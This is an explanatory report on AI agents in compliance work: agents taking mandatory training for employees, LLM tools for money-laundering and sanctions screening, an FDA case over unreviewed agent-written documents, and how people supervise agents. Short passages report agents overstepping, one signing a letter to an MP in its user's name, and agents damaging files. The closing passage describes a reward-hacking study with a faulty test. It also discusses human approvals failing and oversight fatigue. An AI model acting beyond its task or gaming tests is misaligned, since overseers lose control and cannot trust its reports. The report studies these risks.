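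The case for live assessment is strongest where an untrained person can hurt somebody. Radical Compliance expresses little concern about ordinary compliance courses, but more about training for safety procedures, medical procedures and professional licences, which is harder and so more tempting to hand over to an agent. It asks how an aircraft manufacturer's insurers would react if staff had agents complete their safety courses. For such jobs the employer can watch the employee carry out the procedure, as with the technician who has to lock out a machine.

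Group discussion is a cheaper kind of live activity. Achour suggests letting employees use AI openly in a course and having colleagues criticise the results together, for instance by finding what an AI-generated summary leaves out. If employees did this exercise alone and typed in their comments, an agent could write the comments too.

### Letting people skip what they know

Some vendors let employees "test out" by taking a quiz at the start and skipping the material if they pass. Ethena says that on average 80% of its customers' employees pass, and that each saves 45 to 60 minutes. At an employer with 1,000 staff, that would come to 600 to 800 hours. Testing out removes the best excuse for having an agent take the training, which is that the employee already knows the subject. It also leaves more time to train the fifth of staff who don't.

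An unsupervised quiz is the part of a course that AI handles most easily, and Ethena admits that an employee could have an agent take it. Testing out gives employees more reason to cheat, because passing the quiz lets them skip the whole course. The 80% pass rate could mean that employees know the material, that the quiz is too easy, or that some of them had help.

Supervising the quiz would solve much of this problem and save more time than it took. Testing 1,000 people in groups of 20 with a ten-minute quiz would take 50 sessions and about eight hours of supervision. Each person who passed would still save most of an hour. This works only where the training is meant to ensure knowledge and the law allows a quiz to replace it. An employee in California who already knows every answer would still have to sit through the required hour of harassment training.

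## Whether mandatory training works when people take it themselves

When an agent takes a course for an employee, the employee loses only what the course would have taught them, which may be very little. Researchers can most easily measure what training teaches in the case of phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. An employer can train some employees and not others, send fake phishing emails to both groups, and compare how often each group clicks.

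### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a trial of phishing training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. In 2023 the hospital sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months, using ten emails on subjects from a suspended account to a new vacation policy.

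The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. People in the other four groups who clicked immediately saw either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions. Each format came in a general version and a version about the email they had just fallen for.

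| Group | Average share who clicked, over the ten emails | Median time on the training page | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8% | – | – |
| Static page, general | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Static page about the email | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Exercise, general | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Exercise about the email | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

Training lowered the click rate on phishing emails by 1.7 percentage points on average. In a company of 1,000 people, about 120 would click on a given email with training, compared with 138 without it, and an attacker may need only one click. The wording of the email mattered far more, with click rates ranging from 1.8% to 30.8%. A company without a control group could make its training look excellent by sending emails that are easier to spot later in the year.

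The small effect is less surprising given how little training people received. Only those who clicked saw any, about one in ten in a typical month, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Some zero-second sessions may come from browsers that blocked the timer. People completed 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the short sessions.

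The hospital also requires every employee to take an annual online security course with videos and quizzes, which is much closer to the courses that people delegate to AI agents. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. In their statistical model, the odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every 30 days since the course. That change could be due to chance, and if the course worked, the odds should rise as its effect fades.

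This part of the study wasn't randomised, but the system reassigns the course a year after the last completion, so when people take it depends largely on when they joined. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so a lasting benefit from the first course wouldn't show up in the data. New employees might still learn something from it.

For an experienced employee, another round of the course probably has almost no value (L in the formula for time saved) in preventing clicks on phishing links. The course may have benefits that clicks don't measure, such as teaching people to report suspicious emails. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that employees' reports can help a large company detect new attacks quickly. Ho and colleagues didn't measure whether training improves reporting.

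### Better quiz scores, similar conduct

Earlier research was more favourable to training, mostly because it measured how people did on tests. The studies that Ho and colleagues review typically trained university students and then gave them a quiz or asked them to pick out the phishing emails from a selection. Scores rose after training, but in some studies the gain disappeared within one to five months. The participants were also volunteers who paid attention, and in one laboratory study they spent 15 minutes on the material.

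Randomised trials that counted clicks at work found much less benefit. Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a click made people more likely to fall for later phishing emails. In a smaller trial by Caputo and colleagues, described by Ho and colleagues, trained and untrained employees did about equally well. Kweon and colleagues did link more training time to fewer security incidents across 7,089 Korean organisations, but organisations that spend more on training probably spend more on other protection too.

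The quiz scores in completion records measure what employees knew on the day of the course, when the effect of training is largest, rather than how they behave at work. An employer that judges its courses by these scores will overrate them, even if nobody uses an agent to take them.

These results don't carry over directly to harassment, safety or anti-corruption courses. People click on phishing links by mistake, but a manager who takes a bribe usually knows the rule. Knowledge may matter more for bystanders and for supervisors who receive a complaint and don't know that they have to pass it on. Conduct is also harder to measure, because an employer can't simulate harassment the way it simulates phishing. It has to rely on complaints, which can rise after a good course because employees have learned where to complain.

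Employers can more easily observe how people behave in safety work, so they don't have to rely on the phishing trials to judge a course on locking out machines.

### Slides, exercises, reminders and practice

Ho and colleagues found some signs that interactive training works better than a static page of text. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who were given an exercise but didn't finish it. Each additional static page completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking.

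Neither comparison was randomized. Only people who keep clicking can complete several static pages, and people who finish an exercise may already be more careful. Ho and colleagues argue that such differences can't be the whole explanation, because careful people would also have finished the static pages, which showed no benefit. But an exercise takes more effort, and people finished the general exercise half as often as the general static page, so those who finished it were probably a more unusual group.

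In the random comparison, however, employees assigned to exercises clicked at almost the same rate as those assigned to static pages, about 12%. An employer that replaces slides with exercises can expect little improvement unless people also finish them. Making the exercises mandatory may not be enough by itself, since the hospital's annual course was both mandatory and partly interactive.

Reminders may work as well as training. In a later experiment, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that training reduced clicks slightly, but emails warning of consequences for future mistakes worked equally well. Ho and colleagues conclude from this that training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat. Rewards and compulsion didn't make the training more effective.

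Reminders work best when people see them while making a decision, and software can sometimes make the decision safer without a reminder. Ho and colleagues recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the genuine website, and physical security keys. An expense form could show the meal limit as the employee enters the amount, which would probably prevent more mistakes than an annual course on the expenses policy.

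The phishing trials didn't test in-person practice, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether live instructors who respond to each person's misunderstandings could do much better. Cost is the main obstacle to that kind of teaching. In 2016 the US Air Force limited that cost by giving first-aid training only to airmen likely to need it. It stopped requiring all airmen to take a two-hour computer course every three years, according to Air Force Times' *The Air Force just cut 15 queep requirements and streamlined 16 more*. Airmen at dangerous bases or about to deploy still took the course, plus two hours of hands-on practice.

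### What a course does besides teaching

Employers have reasons to keep a course that teaches little. Ho and colleagues note that organisations also train staff to satisfy regulators and insurers, and the training record can help them in court. That protection weakens once an employer knows that agents are taking its courses.

A course also gives everyone the same statement of the rules. When the US Army dropped its resilience training in 2025, retired general Tammy Smith told Task & Purpose that the training had given leaders words for talking to soldiers about setbacks (*Here is the training that the Army says is no longer mandatory*). If an agent completes the module, the team doesn't learn a shared vocabulary, and the manager can no longer assume that they have heard the rules, even though the rules are still published. A one-page summary that the manager reads out in a meeting would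 communicate the rules better than an online course, and in less time.

Training also removes ignorance as an excuse for breaking a rule. This is mostly still true when an agent takes the course, because employees who admit this are admitting to a second offence. But removing the excuse only helps the employer punish people afterwards, and does not prevent violations by employees who would have followed the rule if they had known it.

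### Cutting the requirements

If a course teaches little, the employer can require it less often or drop it. Health services and armed forces have tried both. In a November 2024 letter to hospitals and other health bodies in England, *Statutory and mandatory training (StatMand) programme*, NHS England said there was too much emphasis on completing training and too little on whether it improves outcomes. It also estimated that refresher courses more frequent than national guidance recommends were using up to 100,000 days a year.

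Staff also wasted time repeating the same courses whenever they changed employer within the health service, as junior doctors often do. Since 1 May 2025, 262 NHS bodies have accepted each other's training. NHS England's *Action needed to save up to 200,000 days of staff time* forecasts that this and a new policy on mandatory learning could free up to 200,000 days in a year. About 250,000 people start NHS jobs each year, roughly half of them from another NHS body, and the training takes about a day, which gives 125,000 days of repeated training. NHS England rounded that down to 100,000.

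The letter of November 2024 gives one example of the effect on patients. A large teaching hospital that trains staff in resuscitation every two years, less often than the guidance recommends, remains among the best in its cardiac arrest audit. One hospital's results can't show that less frequent training is safe everywhere, and the 2025 agreement still accepts resuscitation training for only one year. NHS England planned to launch a redesigned national programme in 2025, but in February 2026 a minister still expected it "later this year", according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

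The US Air Force has cut the same kind of training repeatedly. Smith (2007), in *Relief! Air Force reduces, revamps ancillary training*, reports that the service replaced nine courses totaling more than eight hours with three half-hour blocks. Officials estimated that this would save more than six million hours a year and promised a gatekeeper to stop new requirements. By 2016, however, requirements had grown again because new policies often added a course, and an airman who took all 42 of the common extra courses in one year could spend up to 60 hours on them. The Air Force cut that to just under 30 hours by dropping 15 courses and streamlining 16. Barnett, in *AF takes initial steps to reduce training unrelated to primary missions*, reports that it again promised a screening process.

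The Army cut its mandatory courses from 27 a year to 16 in 2025, but Task & Purpose reports that no office tracks the effects. In February 2026 the Army also began requiring its cybersecurity course every five years instead of every year. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy* quotes Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, as saying that annual training had produced no better security outcomes than less burdensome ways of raising awareness. Garciga gave no figures, but his claim fits the results from San Diego. The Pentagon then moved towards a three-year cycle for all troops, while civilian staff and contractors still take the course every year. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told DefenseScoop that less cyber training would save perhaps one or two hours per person a year and leave the forces more exposed.

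NHS England says employees often do mandatory training outside working hours, and an Army leader conceded that soldiers probably did too. Shorter training therefore saves some of their own time, which improves their lives but doesn't necessarily mean they do more work for their employer.

### Skipping what people already know

Letting employees test out, as Ethena does, saves time without dropping the subject. The US military's cybersecurity course lets people test out if they completed the previous version. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JKO News* (2023), users who answer all the questions on a topic correctly skip the rest of it, while those who make a mistake must do all its activities. eIntegrity's *Statutory and Mandatory Training* (2017), a British programme for health staff, lets people test out of whole lessons.

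How many people can skip a course by passing a test depends on the course's difficulty. A blog post by Articulate, which sells software for making courses, describes a company where nearly 70% of employees could skip simple courses of 15 to 30 minutes, but only about 30% could skip more complex ones. The test also takes time. If a five-minute test lets 70% of people skip a 20-minute course, the average time falls to 11 minutes, a saving of nine minutes. If a ten-minute test lets 30% skip an hour-long course, the average falls to 52 minutes, a saving of eight.

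Courses that adapt to what each learner knows may save more time. Amplifire, which sells such software, reports in *Compliance Training* (2025) that its product saved a healthcare employer with 42,894 staff over 49,000 hours, or about 69 minutes each. The figure doesn't measure whether staff followed the rules any better or worse.

| Change | Time saved per person | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
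| NHS bodies accept each other's training | About a day for each person who changes employer | Forecast |
| Air Force merges nine courses (2007) | More than 6.5 hours a year | Official course lengths |
| Air Force cuts or shortens 31 courses (2016) | Up to about 30 hours a year | Official estimate for someone taking all 42 |
| US military requires less cyber training | 1 to 2 hours a year | Critic's estimate |
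| Adaptive compliance courses | About 69 minutes | Vendor |
| Agent takes a 40-minute course | 39 minutes per course | Invented example, with a minute to hand it over |

Having an agent take a course saves an employee more time than any change short of abolishing the course. Across a whole workforce, reducing the requirement usually saves more, because it applies to everyone. If 1,000 employees take a 40-minute course every year, requiring it every three years instead saves about 444 hours a year. If 12% of them, the share in Moodle's survey who had AI take an entire course, secretly do the same, they save 78 hours a year. If everyone did, they would save 650 hours, but the employer would have 1,000 false records.

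Employers can't cut every course, however. The Air Force had to keep courses required by law or Pentagon policy and ask lawmakers and officials to change the rules. An agent can take those courses as easily as any other, so employees may be most tempted to delegate the training that their employer has no power to drop.

Automating a task can sometimes remove the need to train people in it. In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering cuts to mandatory military training. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Cuts Back Cybersecurity Training*, the memo also encouraged automated records management systems, which could make some records training unnecessary. If software files each document correctly, fewer people need to learn the filing rules.

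## Agents doing the work of compliance departments

Liberty University, a private university in Virginia, assigns mandatory training to its staff automatically. According to its *Automating Your Department’s Mandatory Training*, software reads each employee's job profile in the personnel system and puts the right courses into the learning system. It also sends everyone standard notices and shows department heads who has finished. Staff still take the courses, which cover legal duties such as protecting students' records, so the university has automated only the administration, which is output work.

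This system follows fixed rules and doesn't need a language model. Like other scripted automation, it depends on its inputs staying the same, so a department that renames a quiz after creating it disrupts the record of grades. An agent could handle cases the rules don't cover, such as a new employee who submits a certificate for the same course from a previous job.

That flexibility also brings new errors. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), who work for the business software company SAP, simulated companies in which software reacts to events without waiting for a request. For each event, a coordinating system had to choose which specialist agents to call. It did well with fewer than ten to choose from and worse with 200, especially on simple events that needed only one to three agents. The researchers caution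 that the simulation doesn't establish that such systems are ready for real use. Matching a course to a job profile is about as simple as an event can be, so an agent is worth trying only on the exceptions.

### Results to check and judgements to make

Compliance departments do more than assign training courses. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists financial-crime tasks for AI that include summarising evidence, tracing who really owns a company and preparing answers for government examiners. Most of a department's jobs have one part whose result can be checked and another that needs judgement or a person to vouch for it.

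| Job | Checkable output | Judgement or a person's word |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning courses and chasing deadlines | Who owes which course, and who is late | Whether to excuse someone, and the learning itself |
| Tracking rule changes | Old and new wording side by side | What the company must now do differently |
| Screening customers and payments | Whether names and birth dates match a list | Whether unusual behaviour is suspicious |
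| Collecting audit evidence | Logs, settings and dated records | A manager's statement that a control works |
| Drafting safety documents | Whether every required heading is there | Whether the document describes the real workplace |

When the EU amended its AI literacy article in July 2026, an agent could have shown which words had changed, and a lawyer could have checked that in a minute. Deciding whether a company could now shorten its AI literacy course would have taken longer. If the agent had missed the amendment, the lawyer would have had no output to check.

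Similarly, an agent can collect the evidence for a company's accounts, but the chief executive and finance chief must sign them.

### One money-laundering alert from start to finish

A bank's software raises an alert when a customer's payments fit a suspicious pattern, such as a run of cash deposits just below the amount the bank must report. As with sanctions alerts, most are false, and an analyst must record the reason for closing each one or passing it on. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes how a language model could prepare that decision.

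The system first retrieves the rule that set off the alert, the payments in the period, what the bank knows about the customer's business and owners, the bank's policy, and similar past cases. It leaves out records that the analyst has no right to see and policies that newer ones have replaced.

The model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case for a full investigation. It must cite a record for each main claim and list any conflicting or missing evidence. It also suggests next steps, such as looking at a longer period.

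The system tests the result before the analyst sees it by changing one fact. If the argument for escalation depends on a payment to a high-risk account, the system removes that payment and runs the model again. The recommendation should change, and the model should stop citing the payment.

The analyst makes the decision. If an investigation confirms the suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Agents can draft this report too. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) reports that, in an evaluation with experts from a financial technology company, drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators about 61% of their time. Investigators still have to find what is missing from the draft and approve the final text.

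Torres and colleagues checked the system's citations on synthetic data and found that they almost always pointed to valid records (a score of 0.98 out of 1). The cited evidence supported the claims less reliably (0.88), and the system did worse still when a fact changed (0.76). An analyst who only confirms that a cited record exists would therefore miss some unsupported claims.

### Why a 99% accurate system can be useless

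Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and 100 of them launder money. A program that clears everybody is 99.9% accurate but catches no one. Another program catches 90 of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. Its accuracy is 99.0%, so by that measure it looks worse than the program that catches no one.

The second program raises 1,089 alerts, of which 999 are false, so about one in twelve concerns a launderer. At 20 minutes per alert, analysts would spend 363 hours reviewing them.

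Researchers therefore report precision (P), the share of alerts that are correct (8% here), and recall (R), the share of offenders the system catches (90%). They often combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.15 in this example. F1 gives a missed launderer and a false alarm the same weight. A bank that fears a large fine may care far more about the missed launderer, so it needs to see precision and recall separately.

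The number of analysts limits how many alerts a system can usefully raise. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates that, at one hypothetical volume of payments, fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. Clearing them would take nearly 30,000 analysts, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six working hours per analyst. A machine-learning model tuned for high precision would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts, but it would catch only about 3.8% of the laundering. The study relies on tip-offs, audits and information from other institutions to find the rest. A review of only the model's alerts could make it look excellent, because the review would not include the laundering it missed.

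### Missed cases and false alarms

Torres and colleagues report that fixed rules caught 78% of the cases that deserved escalation in their synthetic data, but only 18% of the rules' alerts were right, for an F1 of 0.29. A language model alone reached 0.41, and the full system, with retrieved evidence and the test of changed facts, reached 0.62. Better evidence helped as much as the model did, but 0.62 still leaves many errors. For example, a system would get that score if it caught 62% of the cases and 62% of its alerts were right.

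Figures from a working bank are rarer. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on the proceeds of fraud. A statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts review about 100 of them. The language model's only role is to explain each score in words, and analysts decide what to do.

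In a month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

The 89% may be somewhat too high, because the analysts who confirmed the cases had seen the system's reasons for suspecting them. In Bono's phishing trial, people who saw an agent's verdict were worse at noticing its mistakes. The three language models that the bank compared for writing the reasons sometimes overstated a factor's effect on the score tenfold. The bank chose the most accurate one, and experts periodically review its explanations.

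The number of missed mules is much less certain. In an earlier test, the model missed about one mule in five, but the test covered only cases that somebody had reviewed. If one in 200 unreviewed cases involved a mule, the system would miss about 125 a week, more than the 89 it finds. The bank could estimate the number missed by investigating a random sample of customers with low scores, though many of those investigations would be fruitless.

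Mistakes may also affect some customers more than others. Age influenced a customer's score more than any other factor, and the system flagged older people disproportionately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be easier for criminals to recruit, and say that such factors need regular review.

Agents that investigate more freely can find the right evidence and still fail to recognise it. *AMLBench* (2026) tested an agent that traces stolen cryptocurrency through records of real incidents. Its searches found 84.73% of the relevant transfers on average, but its choices of which transfers to submit varied greatly.

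| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers the agent submitted | Correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AscendEX | 1,389 | 1,010 | 974 |
| ATO | 51 | 333 | 51 |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 49 |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 1 |

In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's search results included all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only one. An investigator could use the AscendEX result with almost no changes. In the Bitpoint case, the investigator would have to discard 599 transfers to keep 49.

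Such an agent can provide a second opinion. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives an agent only the cases that are difficult for a statistical model, and examines whether disagreement between the two can identify cases for a person to review. This saves time only if the two make different mistakes, since no one reviews a case that both get wrong.

### Names on a sanctions list

Screening customers against sanctions lists suits language models better, because much of the work is comparing names, addresses and dates. Older software scores how similar two spellings are, a method called fuzzy matching. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found that language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy matching and detected 11% more of the true matches. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports an F1 score, which reflects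 both false alarms and missed matches, of up to 99.0% for language models, compared with 91.3% for a rule-based program used in production.

At the invented bank, a 92% cut in false alarms would reduce the 999 false alerts to about 80. More than half of the remaining alerts would then be right, and working through the queue would take 57 hours instead of 363. The bank couldn't count on the same improvement for laundering alerts, though, because laundering is harder to recognise than a name.

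A model that reviews sanctions alerts can't catch a listed person whose name never raises one. For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) created 12,200 fictional customers, including people on sanctions lists under different spellings, and gave the resulting 7,383 alerts to three language models that a bank can run on its own computers. The models passed between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people per 1,000 customers to a senior analyst, while a rule based on birth dates passed on 24.4. The software that raised the alerts found only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, or 74% with an added method that compares names by learned similarity. Even with that method, about a quarter of the listed people with these spellings would have become customers without review by a model or analyst.

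A bank also needs the model to pass on the people who are on the list, because a model that cleared every alert would pass on no innocent people but would miss everyone on the list.

### Papers without the work behind them

The US drug regulator, the FDA, has documented a case in which a firm let AI agents write its compliance documents and nobody reviewed them. FDA inspectors visited the firm, a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan, in October 2025. According to the warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner said the firm had used the agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records to comply with the rules.

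The firm had not reviewed those documents properly, which is itself a violation. It also hadn't carried out process validation, the tests that show a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that the AI agent "never told" the firm that validation was required. The inspectors also found insects, filth, and products the firm had released without testing for microbes.

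The AI is not to blame for the whole case, since a firm this careless might have broken the rules with handwritten procedures. But the agent did omit a required test, and even a close reader of the generated documents would not have noticed without knowing that the law required it. Administrators in Microsoft's access-rules trial also struggled to spot missing rules, even with an agent's help. A firm therefore needs a list of requirements from a source other than the agent that drafts its documents.

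The FDA did not tell the firm to stop using AI, but if production resumes, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces for these purposes. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said the action doesn't mean the agency is against AI.

On AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online software shop, the start-up Delve advertises AI agents and a platform that collects evidence automatically, fills in security questionnaires and prepares companies for audits. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT, reports that a pseudonymous former client accuses Delve of generating fake compliance reports, which would be more serious than leaving documents unreviewed. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has since dropped the firm.

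These are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator. According to UDLAP, a Mexican university that summarised TechCrunch's coverage, Delve says its document templates are only starting points. The company offered customers free repeat audits and said it would remove substandard auditing firms from its network. One founder conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

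Whatever the truth about Delve, generated evidence is risky because a template stating that managers review access every quarter reads the same whether or not the reviews took place. An auditor can tell the difference only by asking for something the review would have produced, such as a dated log entry showing that a manager removed a former employee's account.

### Fast paperwork and real hazards

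In workplace safety, a document that doesn't match the facts can lead to an injury. In *The False Comfort of Fast Compliance*, Tobin (2026) warns safety managers that the speed of AI can create false confidence if nobody reviews the content, validates it and ties it to real hazard controls. A hazard control is a measure that protects workers from a danger, such as a guard over a saw blade.

An agent can write a convincing risk assessment for a carpentry workshop in minutes. It may include a line about blade guards because most such assessments have one, but the workshop becomes safer only when somebody fits the guard. Written procedures are among the weaker protections, and safety managers normally prefer to remove a hazard or put a barrier around it before relying on instructions.

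A person writing the assessment by hand usually had to walk through the workshop and look at the saw, which was useful in itself. An employer that hands the writing to an agent may lose that visit too. The employer could use the time saved for more visits, but has to plan them, because the document can now be finished without one.

The best argument for giving this work to agents is that an agent can check every record, while people sample a few. Suppose that ten of a company's 1,000 inspection records have a fault, such as a missing signature. An auditor who reads 25 at random has about a 78% chance of seeing none of the ten. An agent that reads all 1,000, catches 80% of the faulty records and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones would flag about 28, eight of them faulty. The auditor could then read about as many records as before and find far more faults.

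Allen and Hatfield expect that language models will, for now, be too slow and expensive to do more than part of the screening in fast systems such as payments. They see room for wider use in slower work such as opening accounts, and work on safety records is slower still.

A check of every record can still miss a false one. If a supervisor ticks "guard inspected" every Monday without leaving the office, all the records will be in order. An agent could look for contradictions with other data, such as a door log showing that the supervisor never entered the workshop that day, and direct a human inspector to the saw in question.

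## How people supervise agents and who answers for mistakes

An employer can usually correct an agent's mistake on a form, though this takes time. Nobody can take back an email that promises a customer a refund or shows one supplier another's prices. The right supervision therefore depends largely on whether a person can check an action afterwards or must see it before it takes effect.

Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes a harmless example. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent email and social media accounts and a payment card, and asked it to report a pothole in London. The agent found the right address and sent a complaint, which was all the job required. It then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her real name.

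### Four ways to supervise an agent

Suppose that an agent sends 300 emails a month to suppliers and that nine of them contain a serious mistake.

A supervisor who takes 30 seconds to approve each of 300 emails before it goes out spends two and a half hours a month on approvals. An attentive supervisor could stop every email that contains a mistake. But an agent may also ask permission to open a page or read a file, so there can be far more requests than emails. A request may also look harmless because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action isn't always in the action. For example, attaching a spreadsheet seems fine to a supervisor who doesn't know that the agent copied staff salaries into it an hour earlier.

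Reviewing only the finished work takes little effort for a form and catches errors that show in the result, such as a wrong amount, but it doesn't show what the agent did along the way. Somebody checking the pothole report would have found a correct complaint and no sign of the letter. For emails, the review comes too late unless the agent stops at drafts, in which case the supervisor is back to reading all 300.

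Sampling takes the least time. Reading 30 of the 300 emails takes 15 minutes and has about a 62% chance of finding at least one of the nine bad ones. It lets the employer estimate how often the agent fails, but it doesn't protect the suppliers, because the agent has already sent the sampled emails.

With an alarm, the agent works alone until a program detects signs of trouble and alerts a person. If the program flags 5% of the emails, the supervisor reads 15, which takes less than ten minutes. The program misses problems that look normal, and it can recognise a bank account number much more easily than an offer the sales manager hasn't approved. An alarm can prevent harm if it holds the email until somebody responds. Once a customer has complained, the supervisor can only try to fix the problem, and at Alibaba such late interventions went badly.

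Employers can combine these arrangements. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets an automated check approve every command the agent runs while working on his own code. When the agent reviews a colleague's code, he reads each review before it goes out. Similarly, an office could let an agent fill in internal forms alone but have a person read every message before it leaves the team.

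### What people let through

Having people approve each action works only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

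Adding the people's decisions to the automated check would have made almost no difference. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own, which may have made them careless. Real customers approve 97% of the agent's requests, but most requests are harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. The same customers reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. People may think harder about one question on the whole task than about 30 on its steps, but they may also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

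People did much better in an experiment that used plain-language requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each participant used one of three designs.

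| Design | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model approves some actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets standing rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Clear wording probably explains only part of the better result. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were out of bounds, and people look harder for something that turns up often. An office agent that oversteps once in a hundred actions is closer to the Anthropic test, which had one dangerous request among dozens of routine ones.

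Even the group asked to approve every action let through some that nobody could undo. Seven of its 34 members approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, and 12 approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Thirty approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which was sensible, though Yan counts it as excess because nobody had asked for it.

The poor result for standing rules is surprising, since they should let people decide in advance, while they are calm. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules could hardly have helped much, because "ask" only postpones the decision. When the assistant then asked, participants approved two thirds of the excess actions. Recruitment for this group continued after the other two were complete, so its members may have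 differed from theirs.

Many people eventually let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a program that refers 500 actions a day to a person can have a worse outcome than one that refers five, because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. This comes from modelling, not a study of reviewers, but the testers' decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic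 call approval fatigue a core weakness of asking about every action. The paper lists alternatives, such as reviewing plans and flagging only irreversible actions, and reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down deliberately.

### Over-trust and lost skill

Even a rested reviewer may trust the agent too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. The phishing analysts, for example, missed more attacks when they could see the agent's verdicts. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided would reduce the effect, but the reviewer would then have to redo the whole job, and most of the saving would be lost.

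Mitchell and colleagues also describe a problem that develops more slowly. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

The best-known recent figures on whether people lose skills when they rely on AI come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect for expense claims or access reviews, but a clerk who hasn't coded an invoice in a year will probably be slower to notice a wrong code.

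Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own tiredness, and planting errors to keep them alert. Planted errors also let an employer measure the share of failures that reviewers catch, which it would otherwise have to guess. But they take time to prepare, and somebody has to make sure none end up in the real accounts. Rotation also makes it harder for reviewers to build expertise, because someone who moves on every month never learns what a normal supplier file looks like.

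### What agents do under loose supervision

A mistake that slips past a reviewer matters more if other agents copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested for such copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several automatic tests, one of which was faulty and failed correct code. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

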